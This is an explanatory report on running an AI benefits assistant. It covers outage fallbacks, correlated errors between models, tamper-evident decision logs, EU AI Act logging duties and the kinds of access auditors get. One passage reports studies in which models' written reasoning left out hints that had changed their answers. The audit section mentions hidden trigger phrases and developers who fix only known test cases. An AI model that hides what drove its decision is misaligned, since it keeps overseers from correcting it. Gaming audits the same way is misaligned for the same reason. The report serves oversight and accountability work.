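Suppose the assistant stops and staff decide applications in the order they arrive. The queue grows by 700 a day, so someone who applies t working days into the outage has 700t people ahead of them. At 300 decisions a day, staff take about 2.3t working days to reach that application. If the outage continues, anyone who applies after about 2.1 working days will get a late decision.

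None of these delays shows up until just over seven days into the outage, when the first decision is late. By then another 5,000 people are waiting, and all of them will get late decisions too unless the assistant comes back almost immediately. A manager who waits for the first missed deadline before calling the second supplier will be calling about five days too late.

The seven-day limit is one case of a general rule. If staff can decide a share s of new cases by hand, an outage of L days leaves the returning assistant (1 − s)L days of work, which must not exceed five. So:

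L = 5 ÷ (1 − s)

| Cases staff decide each day | Wait for someone who applies t days in | Longest outage, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No decision until the assistant returns | 5.0 |
| 150 | 5.7t | 5.9 |
| 200 | 4.0t | 6.3 |
| 300 | 2.3t | 7.1 |
| 583 | 0.7t | 12.0 |

The first row shows that an office with no caseworkers could get through a five-day outage, because applicants are not owed a decision any sooner. Having its full staff would extend that by only about two days. To get through an outage as long as the June suspension, the office would need enough people to decide 583 cases a day, nearly twice its current staff.

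Caseworkers can help more by deciding urgent cases first than by taking cases in order. If no more than 300 applicants a day need money urgently, staff can decide all of those cases promptly for as long as the outage lasts, while everyone else waits. But somebody has to sort 1,000 applications every morning, which leaves less time for deciding them. The office should work out the sorting rule in advance, because "urgent" is hard to define fairly when thousands of people are waiting.

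The table also suggests that if caseworkers who are out of practice decide 200 cases a day instead of 300, the office loses less than a day of endurance. A loss of accuracy would be worse. If their error rate also rose from 2% to 10%, they would make 20 wrong decisions a day, compared with 6 at their old speed and accuracy. Experienced colleagues might catch some of these, but they would be busy with the queue.

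Shelby gives no measurements of how quickly people lose such skills, so the office would have to take its own. The weekly sample of 100 cases that caseworkers decide without the assistant's drafts also keeps them in practice and shows how long a case takes them. To measure their accuracy, a senior colleague would have to review the cases where a caseworker and the assistant disagree, because the caseworker may be wrong. The work should rotate among caseworkers, or many of them will go a year without deciding a case from scratch.

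### What two suppliers have in common

In a long outage, a tested second supplier can take all 1,000 cases, many more than caseworkers could handle. It adds less protection if the two suppliers are likely to fail together.

Suppose two AI suppliers are each unavailable for 1% of working hours, or 2.5 working days a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 12 minutes a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime instead comes from a cloud company whose computers they both rent, both will be down at once for about half a working day a year, 20 times as long.

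The benefits office could tolerate even half a day without any model. That would leave 350 cases undecided, which staff working alongside the assistant could clear in a little over a day once a model is available again. A service that has to answer within seconds, such as an emergency line, could not tolerate the outage so easily. For an office with a five-day deadline, rare outages that last for weeks are more dangerous than frequent ones that last for hours.

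A legal order can last for weeks, and two suppliers in the same country answer to the same government. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan reports. This delayed a launch but didn't remove a model people already relied on, so it is weaker evidence of a shared risk than the Fable 5 order. Still, some European lawmakers described the US government's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". An office outside the United States that worries about this would need a supplier under a different government, or an open-weight model on its own machines, at a cost similar to those compared earlier.

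Suppliers may also share dependencies that no customer can see. Shelby points out that a few companies supply the leading models and that the infrastructure beneath them is more concentrated still. Each customer's choice of supplier may be reasonable, but together these choices create a common weakness. When a popular model disappears, its customers are also likely to turn to the same few alternatives at once. A second supplier that handled 300 test cases without trouble in March may not have the capacity for 1,000 a day during that surge, so the contract should reserve it. The authorities that supervise critical suppliers should look for dependence across the whole industry.

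The office's own systems can cut it off from both suppliers at once. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between an organisation's applications and its models, so that engineers can replace one model with another. This is good advice, but every request then passes through that layer, and if the layer fails, the office can reach neither supplier. A failure of the office's login system would have the same effect. The table compares three fallbacks, assuming that the office has tested each one.

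| Event | Older model from the same supplier | Second supplier | Caseworkers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws one model | Works | Works | Last seven days |
| The office may no longer use the supplier | Fails | Works | Last seven days |
| A cloud company that both suppliers use breaks down | Probably fails | Fails | Last seven days |
| A law forbids sending case data to outside companies | Fails | Fails | Last seven days |
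| The office's own network breaks down | Fails | Fails | Fail, unless they have paper files |

Offering the same model through several cloud providers, as Anthropic does, helps in the third event but not in the first. In June the company shut off access to Fable 5 through every channel at once.

### Two models that make the same mistakes

The second supplier's model could also check the first model's decisions, so that a caseworker looks only at cases on which the two disagree. Whether this works depends on how often both models are wrong about the same case.

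Let p be the chance that each model decides a case wrongly, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always go wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of cases (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09).

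Suppose each decision is either to pay or to refuse, so two models that are both wrong about a case always agree. Of 1,000 cases a day, the first model gets 100 wrong. If the models' errors are independent, the second model disagrees with 90 of those, and staff have 180 disagreements to review in all. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second model disagrees with only 36, and staff have 72 disagreements to review. In that case, 64 people a day would get a wrong decision that both models had approved, compared with 10 if the errors were independent. The arrangement would still seem to be going well, because the models agree more and the caseworkers have less to do.

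Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If each model is wrong on 2% of cases, as the office normally expects, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.04%. With a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on about 1.2%, or 30 times as many.

### Programs written separately

N-version programming, which predates language models, was meant to provide this kind of protection. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whichever answer most of the programs give. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

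Researchers had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible threat. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but they found the same parts of the problem hard, and some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings of geometry at both universities.

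Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Changing the language or the company behind the agent did not eliminate these shared failures.

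Voting still reduced failures. The researchers had all 17,296 possible groups of three programs vote. Groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method.

The averages make voting look somewhat better than it was, because one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound programs will always outvote it. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. We would expect this if voting removed the mistakes made by only one program but not the shared ones. The most common shared mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contained them.

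### How closely language models' errors agree

Models' errors also overlap when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

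Errors were more alike between models from the same company. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. An office that picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that fail in similar ways.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, fewer than 1% would have had none. Part of this gap is harmless, because good judges should agree about unsuitable candidates, but it shows that a second application does little to help someone the models misjudge.

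The evidence closest to benefits decisions comes from law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no voting rule could identify which one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found a similar result on medical questions. In groups of three models, all three often gave the same wrong answer, including in many of the groups' high-risk errors.

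Estimates of the correlation itself vary with the task:

- Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured 0.40 between four families of small open models, and 0.68 between copies of the same model. Their questions deliberately targeted popular misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found 0.59 between different small models that were making rough numerical estimates.
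- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

Spiro's figure is probably too high for this purpose. He defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who both sensibly say 50% will therefore have the same error every time, although neither has made a mistake. A correlation of 0.6 is a plausible assumption for the benefits assistant, but none of these tasks closely resembles deciding a housing claim.

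Begin and colleagues use a formula that converts a correlation into the number of independent models that a group of N is worth:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, two models are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to about 1.6. The limit, however many models are used, is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. A third or fourth supplier would therefore help very little in catching errors, though it might still be useful in an outage.

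### Where the shared errors come from

This is partly because companies train their models on much of the same text. Later training can make the problem worse. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models rate more highly. The correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Because the comparison was between copies of the same model, it doesn't directly show that preference optimisation makes different companies' models more alike.

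Models trained on the same data can all fail on the same rare cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified people who make up a share p of the population. If a set of n training examples includes none of them, every model trained on that set may reject them all. The chance that the set includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the group is one in 1,000 people and the set has 1,000 examples, this chance is about 37%. Getting it below 1% takes about 4,600 examples, and training more models on the original 1,000 does not reliably help.

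If a benefits office uses the same 1,000 past cases to write instructions and tests for models from two suppliers, the instructions and tests for both models may omit the same rare kind of applicant. The office would do better to draw new cases for the second model and deliberately add some from groups that are easy to miss, such as people who apply through a relative.

Caseworkers may also share some of the models' errors. Spiro compared forecasts people made before ChatGPT with the errors of later models, and found that people and models tended to lean the same way on the same topics. The evidence is weak because the comparison covered only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learned these habits from human writing. A caseworker who decides a case without seeing the draft is still a better check than a second model, because she can phone the applicant and ask for a payslip.

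### Using the second model

Choosing a model from a different family helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that groups of different models gained more from voting than repeated attempts by one model. But the gain was less than half of what would be expected if the models failed independently, and no group beat the best single model. The office should therefore use the model that makes fewer mistakes for everyday decisions and keep the other as a standby, instead of letting them vote.

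The office could still send cases where the models disagree to a caseworker, as long as nobody treats agreement as proof. To find out how useful this check is, the office can run both models on past cases with known answers and count how often both get the same case wrong. This takes a large set of cases. If each model is wrong 2% of the time, a set of 300 contains about six errors by each, which is too few to estimate the overlap. A set of 5,000 would contain about 100 errors by each.

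The overlap also matters when the office withdraws a model because its decisions have become less accurate. If the supplier caused this with a bad update, the office can fix it by switching to the second model after the usual checks. But if accuracy fell because more applicants now live on irregular income, the second model may misjudge the same people, and switching suppliers would take days and fix little. The office should look at which cases went wrong before it switches. If they are mostly of one kind, it can send that kind to caseworkers, who can take up to 300 a day, and leave the assistant running for everyone else.

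## What must be recorded to make an AI system auditable?

On 3 March the benefits office refuses an applicant housing support because it puts her yearly income at 31,200, above the limit of 24,000. She appeals on 20 October, saying she earns 1,800 a month, or 21,600 a year. By then the supplier has retired the model that drafted the refusal. The caseworker who approved the refusal has handled thousands of cases since and doesn't remember this one, so the auditor has to rely on what the office recorded in March.

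If the office kept only the application and the refusal letter, the auditor can't tell where the income figure of 31,200 came from. The income tool may have returned it, or the assistant may have misread a correct reply. Or the applicant may have earned that much in March and less since. Each possibility needs a different remedy.

### The contents of the record

The auditor can work out which fields the record needs by asking what would remain unknown without each one.

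| Field | Entry for this case | What the auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form and attachments as they arrived, including a letter about a job the applicant left in January | Whether she gave the office the right information |
| Model version and settings | The supplier's full version identifier | Whether the office had tested this model |
| Instruction version | Version 14, which says to take income from the database | Whether the assistant followed its instructions |
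| Retrieved documents | The housing rules in force on 3 March | Whether the assistant applied the right limit |
| Tool calls and results | An income lookup with her number, which returned two jobs paying 1,800 and 800 a month | Whether the error began in the database or the model |
| Output | The draft refusal before anyone edited it | Who wrote the reason in the letter |
| Human action | A named caseworker approved the draft after 40 seconds without opening the attachments | Whether anybody checked it |
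| Time | When each step began and ended | Whether approval came before the refusal took effect |
| Authority | The permission that lets the assistant write drafts to the file, and the rule that lets this caseworker refuse claims | Whether the office had allowed each step |

This record makes the case easy to solve. The two jobs add up to 2,600 a month, or 31,200 a year, but the applicant had already left the second one. The database was out of date, the assistant's instructions were to rely on it, and the caseworker did not read the letter that would have corrected it. A new model with the same instructions would probably have made the same mistake.

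Some fields need more than a link or a name. A link to the housing rules shows the auditor the rules as they stand in October, so the office has to keep a copy of the version the assistant read. The supplier may have changed the model without renaming it, so the office should also keep the results of that week's canary cases.

Inaccurate clocks can also mislead an auditor. If the case-file system's clock is two minutes slow, it may record a refusal at 10:01 that a caseworker approved at 10:02, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the refusal came before the approval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, asks developers to justify the accuracy of their timestamps and, where feasible, to keep entries in the order events happened. It also requires logs to let people trace connections between events where managing the risk calls for it.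 The simplest way for the office to do this is to put the case number and a number identifying the assistant's run on every entry.

An AI system should also record when a required step does not happen. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from a European standards body, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. If the rules require a second caseworker to review refusals for disabled applicants and nobody does, the system should record the missing review when the decision goes out, so that an auditor does not have to spot the gap among thousands of entries.

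The ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this may change later. For example, when the office extends the assistant from housing support to disability benefits, it may need to start recording which medical evidence the assistant read. The office should therefore keep old versions of its logging rules, so that an auditor can tell whether a field is empty because there was nothing to record or because nobody was collecting it yet.

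### Reconstructing, reproducing and explaining

The auditor above reconstructed the decision by establishing what information went in, what each person and component did, and what came out. CEN's test for traceability under European law is similar in that the logs should let an authority reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose.

To reproduce the output, the auditor would have to run the model again on the same input and get the same draft. The auditor can't do this in October because the supplier has retired the model. Even if the model were still available, a matching draft would show only that the recorded input could have produced the recorded output, not whether the caseworker read the letter.

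If the model is still available, the auditor can investigate what caused the decision by changing one part of the input and running both versions many times. Suppose the assistant drafts a refusal in 97 of 100 runs with the original input, but in only 2 of 100 when she removes the second job from the database's reply. That is strong evidence that the second job led to the refusal, although it reveals little about the calculation inside the model.

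An office that wants explanations of this kind after it loses access to a model could run such tests on a sample of refusals beforehand. It can't test every case that someone will later dispute, so the record must be good enough to reconstruct the decision without the model.

### Why the same application can get different drafts

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "refuse" a 70% chance and "request" a 30% chance at some point in the draft, about three runs in ten will produce a request for more information from the applicant instead of a refusal.

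Operators can turn this randomness off by always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero, but the output may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" as the birthplace of the physicist Richard Feynman and eight with "New York City".

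The cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A supplier's computers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. This may change which of two nearly equal probabilities is larger. The wording of the applicant's refusal could therefore depend on how busy the supplier was, which the office cannot record.

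The Thinking Machines team rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. That delay would matter little to an office with 1,000 cases a day. But only the organization or person running the model can make this change, and an auditor repeating the run years later will still need the same model and compatible software and hardware.

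Other researchers try to verify a run without reproducing it exactly. In *TOPLOC* (2025), by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, the operator saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model recalculates those values and accepts small rounding differences. The method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a draft of 800 tokens needs about 6.5 kB. This would help an office that suspects its hosting company of substituting a cheaper open-weight model. The checker needs a copy of the model, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

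Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem by letting someone check a calculation without seeing the model's parameters, but they take much more computing. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, even one proof per case would take the office 250 hours of computing a day. Either method could confirm which model wrote the refusal, but neither would show that the applicant had left her second job.

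### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer, so an auditor cannot assume it is a full explanation. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. In cases where the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

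Suppose the applicant's file contained an old note that called her unreliable. The assistant's reasoning might discuss only her income, even if the note had changed the decision. An auditor who read that reasoning would find it sensible and miss the note's influence. A better test would be to remove the note, run the case again and see whether the decision changes.

The hints in that experiment were simple enough for a model to use without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR (2025) repeated the test with hints that required calculation and found that models nearly always revealed that they had used them. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for checking a long benefits calculation than for detecting a slight prejudice. Both studies used models from 2025, so an office should test its current model with planted notes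 before relying on either result.

The model's reasoning is still worth keeping as part of the output. If the model wrote "the file says she is unreliable, so I will refuse", the auditor has found a serious problem, though the auditor learns much less if no such statement appears. Some suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the office should record whether it has the full text or a summary.

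### Making later changes visible

A complete record is of little use if staff can rewrite it before an audit. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out that whoever controls the machine storing ordinary application logs can edit those logs without anyone noticing.

A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a slightly different text gives an unrelated one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a code. In a chain, the software calculates the code of each entry from its content and the code of the entry before it:

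hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income lookup returns 1,800 and 800 a month | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Assistant drafts a refusal | 7c1e | b48a |
| 3 | Caseworker approves the refusal | b48a | 52f0 |

Suppose a technician later changes 800 to 0 in entry 1 to hide the database's mistake. The code of entry 1 becomes e93d, but entry 2 still contains the old code, 7c1e, so the auditor can see that something is wrong. To hide the change, the technician would also have to replace the old code in entry 2, which would change entry 2's own code, and then do the same for entry 3.

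Anyone can use a hash function, so a technician who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain in a moment. He can also delete entry 3, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it. The chain protects the log only if someone else knows what the latest code should be or the technician cannot produce a valid seal for a new code.

A digital signature provides such a seal. The logging software signs each code with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. The Help Net Security contributor, who is developing a product of this kind, recommends signing every action with a key the agent doesn't hold and storing the result where the agent can't reach it. At the benefits office, the database technicians shouldn't hold the key either.

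Xu tested a related design along with the action ledger described earlier. The sealed log revealed all 89 known cases of tampering, with no false alarms in 1,000 clean runs, while a version without seals or checks of the full history revealed none. But Xu's design uses the same secret to create and check seals, so an auditor who could check the log could also forge it. It also doesn't protect against someone who steals the secret, and signatures have the same weakness if someone steals the signing key.

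Outside timestamps limit which entries a thief or a dishonest insider can change undetected. Every evening the office could send its latest code to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service learns nothing about the applicant because it receives only the code. If the office rewrites the March entries in October, the new chain won't produce the code that the service signed in March. A change made on the afternoon of 3 March, before that evening's code went out, would still go undetected. The office could shorten this gap by sending codes every hour.

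These methods can show that an entry has not changed since someone outside recorded its code, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. The database returned two jobs on 3 March, and the chain would preserve that result even though it was wrong. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged, such as a phone call in which the applicant told a caseworker about her old job.

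The office can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with other records. If the case-file system contains 1,000 decisions for a day and the log covers 997, three are missing. The supplier's bill can serve as another check, because it lists requests and the office's staff cannot delete entries from it.

### Signatures that remain useful for years

A signature's reliability depends on the mathematics behind it. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public faces no immediate threat and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

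Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that a senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery valid and said it related to algorithms now in use. An office can't tell from this whether its log signatures are affected, but it can consider what would happen to its records if they were.

Suppose an attacker learns in 2031 how to forge signatures made with the office's 2026 method. He could write a false approval, date it 3 March 2026 and give it a signature that passes every check. The genuine entries would not change, but nobody could use their signatures to tell them from forgeries. Website operators can just switch to a new method, but the office would still have years of old records that somebody might dispute.

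The office can prevent this by renewing the protection before the old method fails. It checks the old signatures, signs the records again with a newer method and obtains a new outside timestamp. An auditor in 2036 can then see that the records existed in this form while the old signature was still trustworthy. If only the signature method is in doubt, signing the last code in the chain is enough. If the hash function is in doubt too, the software must calculate new codes from all the original records, so the office needs to have kept them. Renewal in 2032 would be too late, because the forgeries might already be among the records.

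To make renewal possible, the office should store the name of the signing method with every signature and keep the method itself in a replaceable part of the software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports similar advice from the US National Security Agency on 2 December. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to list everything that depends on cryptography, including digital signatures, and to leave enough processing power and memory for future algorithms.

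A newer signature method may still need to be replaced later. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No working systems were at risk, but HAWK's designers had meant it to last. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, advises organisations to consider combining methods that rest on different mathematics. If the office signs its daily code with two such methods and an auditor accepts the code only if both signatures are valid, a forger has to break both methods. The second signature adds almost no work because the office signs only one code a day.

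### European law and the logging standards

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after release, and monitor it in operation.

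The article specifies very little about what a log must contain. Its only detailed list is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A benefits office has no such list, so its log could meet the article's general wording and still omit the version of the instructions, which the auditor needed in October.

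Article 12 doesn't mention tampering either. An unsigned log that matches the supplier's bill and the applicant's own letters has some value as evidence, so Help Net Security's contributor goes too far in arguing that a log somebody can silently alter has none. A signed log that leaves out the relevant events would still fail to meet the article's purpose, although the contributor argues that any system of chained signatures with an outside key will meet it.

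Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it into service under their own name. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, which use a system under their own authority. A benefits office that built its assistant around a rented model could be both a provider and a deployer. It would not control the supplier's internal logs, so it should use the contract to secure any it needs.

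Six months would not have been enough here, because an office that deleted the March record on 3 September would have had nothing to show the auditor in October. Since the period must suit the system's purpose, an office whose applicants can appeal for a year should keep the record for at least a year, and until any appeal ends. CEN's draft also requires that, if an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs last until people can identify the harm and trace its source. A family that loses its home after a wrong refusal would be a strong case for applying this rule.

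The standards that should supply the missing detail are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970 describes what to log in any AI system, and CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin. An office that waited for it would have little time to change its software, and every case it decided in the meantime would have an incomplete record.

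VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the details that the ISO/IEC draft calls for when recording errors, including the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the steps taken to recover. An auditor could use these details to check whether the assistant drafted a refusal after the income lookup had failed twice.

### Privacy, security and storage

Storage is the easiest requirement to estimate. Xu's full design used about 10 kB more per action than the simplest version. With 1,000 cases a day and ten actions in each, the office would need about 100 MB of extra storage a day, or 25 GB in a year of 250 working days, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Scanned attachments take up far more space, but the office already keeps them in the case file. The log can hold each scan's code and location instead of a second copy, as long as nobody deletes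 the original before the log.

Privacy is a harder problem. A full record copies incomes, illnesses and family circumstances into a system that technicians and auditors can read. Data protection law may require the office to delete this information once it no longer needs it, but deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain fail its checks.

The usual solution is to keep the personal details in a separate store and put only their codes in the chain, so that the office can delete the details without breaking the chain. However, someone could still work out a deleted income from its code, because a laptop can calculate the codes of all 100,000 or so whole-number incomes below 100,000 almost instantly and find the match. The software should therefore add a long random number to each detail before calculating its code, store that number with the detail and delete both together.

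The log is also attractive to attackers because it holds thousands of people's details and shows how the office's safeguards work. Software should remove passwords and access keys from tool calls before recording them. Staff fixing software errors can usually work with entries that omit names, while an auditor investigating an appeal needs the whole case. VDE notes that the ISO/IEC draft lets outsiders receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them afterwards.

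To check whether the assistant refuses disabled applicants unfairly, an auditor has to compare those it refused with similar people whose claims it approved. The office could save space and reduce the privacy risk by keeping full records for refusals and much less for most approvals, which applicants seldom dispute. But it would need to keep a random sample of approvals in the same detail as refusals, including whether each applicant was disabled, even though a cautious privacy officer would want to delete that information first.

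## Who can audit an AI system, and when does an audit go out of date?

An audit is limited by who carries it out, how much the office and its supplier let them see, and when it takes place, even if there is a complete record of every refusal. An auditor who examined the benefits assistant in March saw one model, following one set of instructions and deciding the claims of people who applied that spring. The supplier has retired that model by October, when the refused applicant appeals.

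### Four kinds of auditor

An internal audit team usually has the most access. In the benefits office, its members could read any log and sit beside caseworkers as they approve drafts. But they work for the managers whose decisions they are checking, and a critical report could hurt their careers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does not count such teams as independent, even when they are separate from the people who build the product. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about companies that certify their own work.

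An outside firm that the developer hires sees only what its contract allows. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only part of the pressure to report favorably, because the developer can hire another firm next year. Brundage and colleagues point to accounting failures such as Enron, where auditors relied on a few large clients for most of their income. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees may count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited only the leading AI developers would need at least ten clients of equal size to stay within 10%, and there are few such developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditor and client, and standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want new ways to pay auditors so that auditors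 don't depend on the companies they audit.

Regulators may have the legal power to demand documents, and the organisations they inspect can't replace them with another auditor. Their main difficulty is a lack of expertise, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Another problem is that the inspectors of a public benefits office may answer to the same ministers as its managers.

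Independent researchers and campaigners choose their own questions, but developers often give them no more access than ordinary users. A charity that helps claimants could collect refusal letters and notice a pattern the office has missed. It couldn't estimate how common the fault is, because it mostly sees letters from people with complaints. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes that no single type of auditor has a complete view. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

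### What queries alone can show

The most limited access an auditor can have is black-box access, which means sending the system inputs and reading its outputs. For the benefits assistant, she could check the claim that an applicant's address makes no difference to the decision by submitting 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address and comparing the drafts.

She could not check the claim that the assistant will never approve an applicant above the income limit. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers. At 1,000 a day, trying them all would take nearly three years, without counting anything she could write in the free-text box.

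Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) base much of their case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* on the limits of testing a system only through queries. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, and ordinary test sets often miss rare failures, such as a hidden phrase that changes a model's behaviour. Queries also don't reveal which component is responsible. If an assistant declines to answer a question, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter around it refused. A developer who learns the test cases can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

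*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at a minimum, querying the system. Queries show how the real system behaves, while documents show only how people meant it to behave. Queries also work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. This position is compatible with the argument that queries alone are not enough.

### Access to internals, documents and staff

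With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's parameters and internal calculations and train it further. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets the auditor search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by guessing. A little extra training can also reveal abilities that the model has but doesn't normally show. Grey-box access provides only some of this access, such as the probability of each next token.

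In the benefits office, an auditor with white-box access could investigate the claim that an applicant's disability doesn't affect the model's draft decisions about income. She could look for internal signals that track disability and see whether changing them changes the draft, but current methods would give her evidence, not proof. She could not check whether caseworkers read the attachments before they approve a refusal, because nothing inside the model records that. To give her white-box access, the office would need an open-weight model or, if it rents the model, the supplier's agreement.

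Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean information about how people built and deployed a system, including its code, training data, documents and internal test results. Auditors can add to this by interviewing staff. An auditor with this access could check the claim about attachments by comparing what caseworkers tell her with the log of which attachments they opened. But she could not confirm from documents and interviews alone that the assistant follows its written instructions, so she would also have to run it.

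Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose which of the three kinds of access they had, because each supports very different conclusions. For example, a finding of no bias means little if readers don't know what access the auditor had.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

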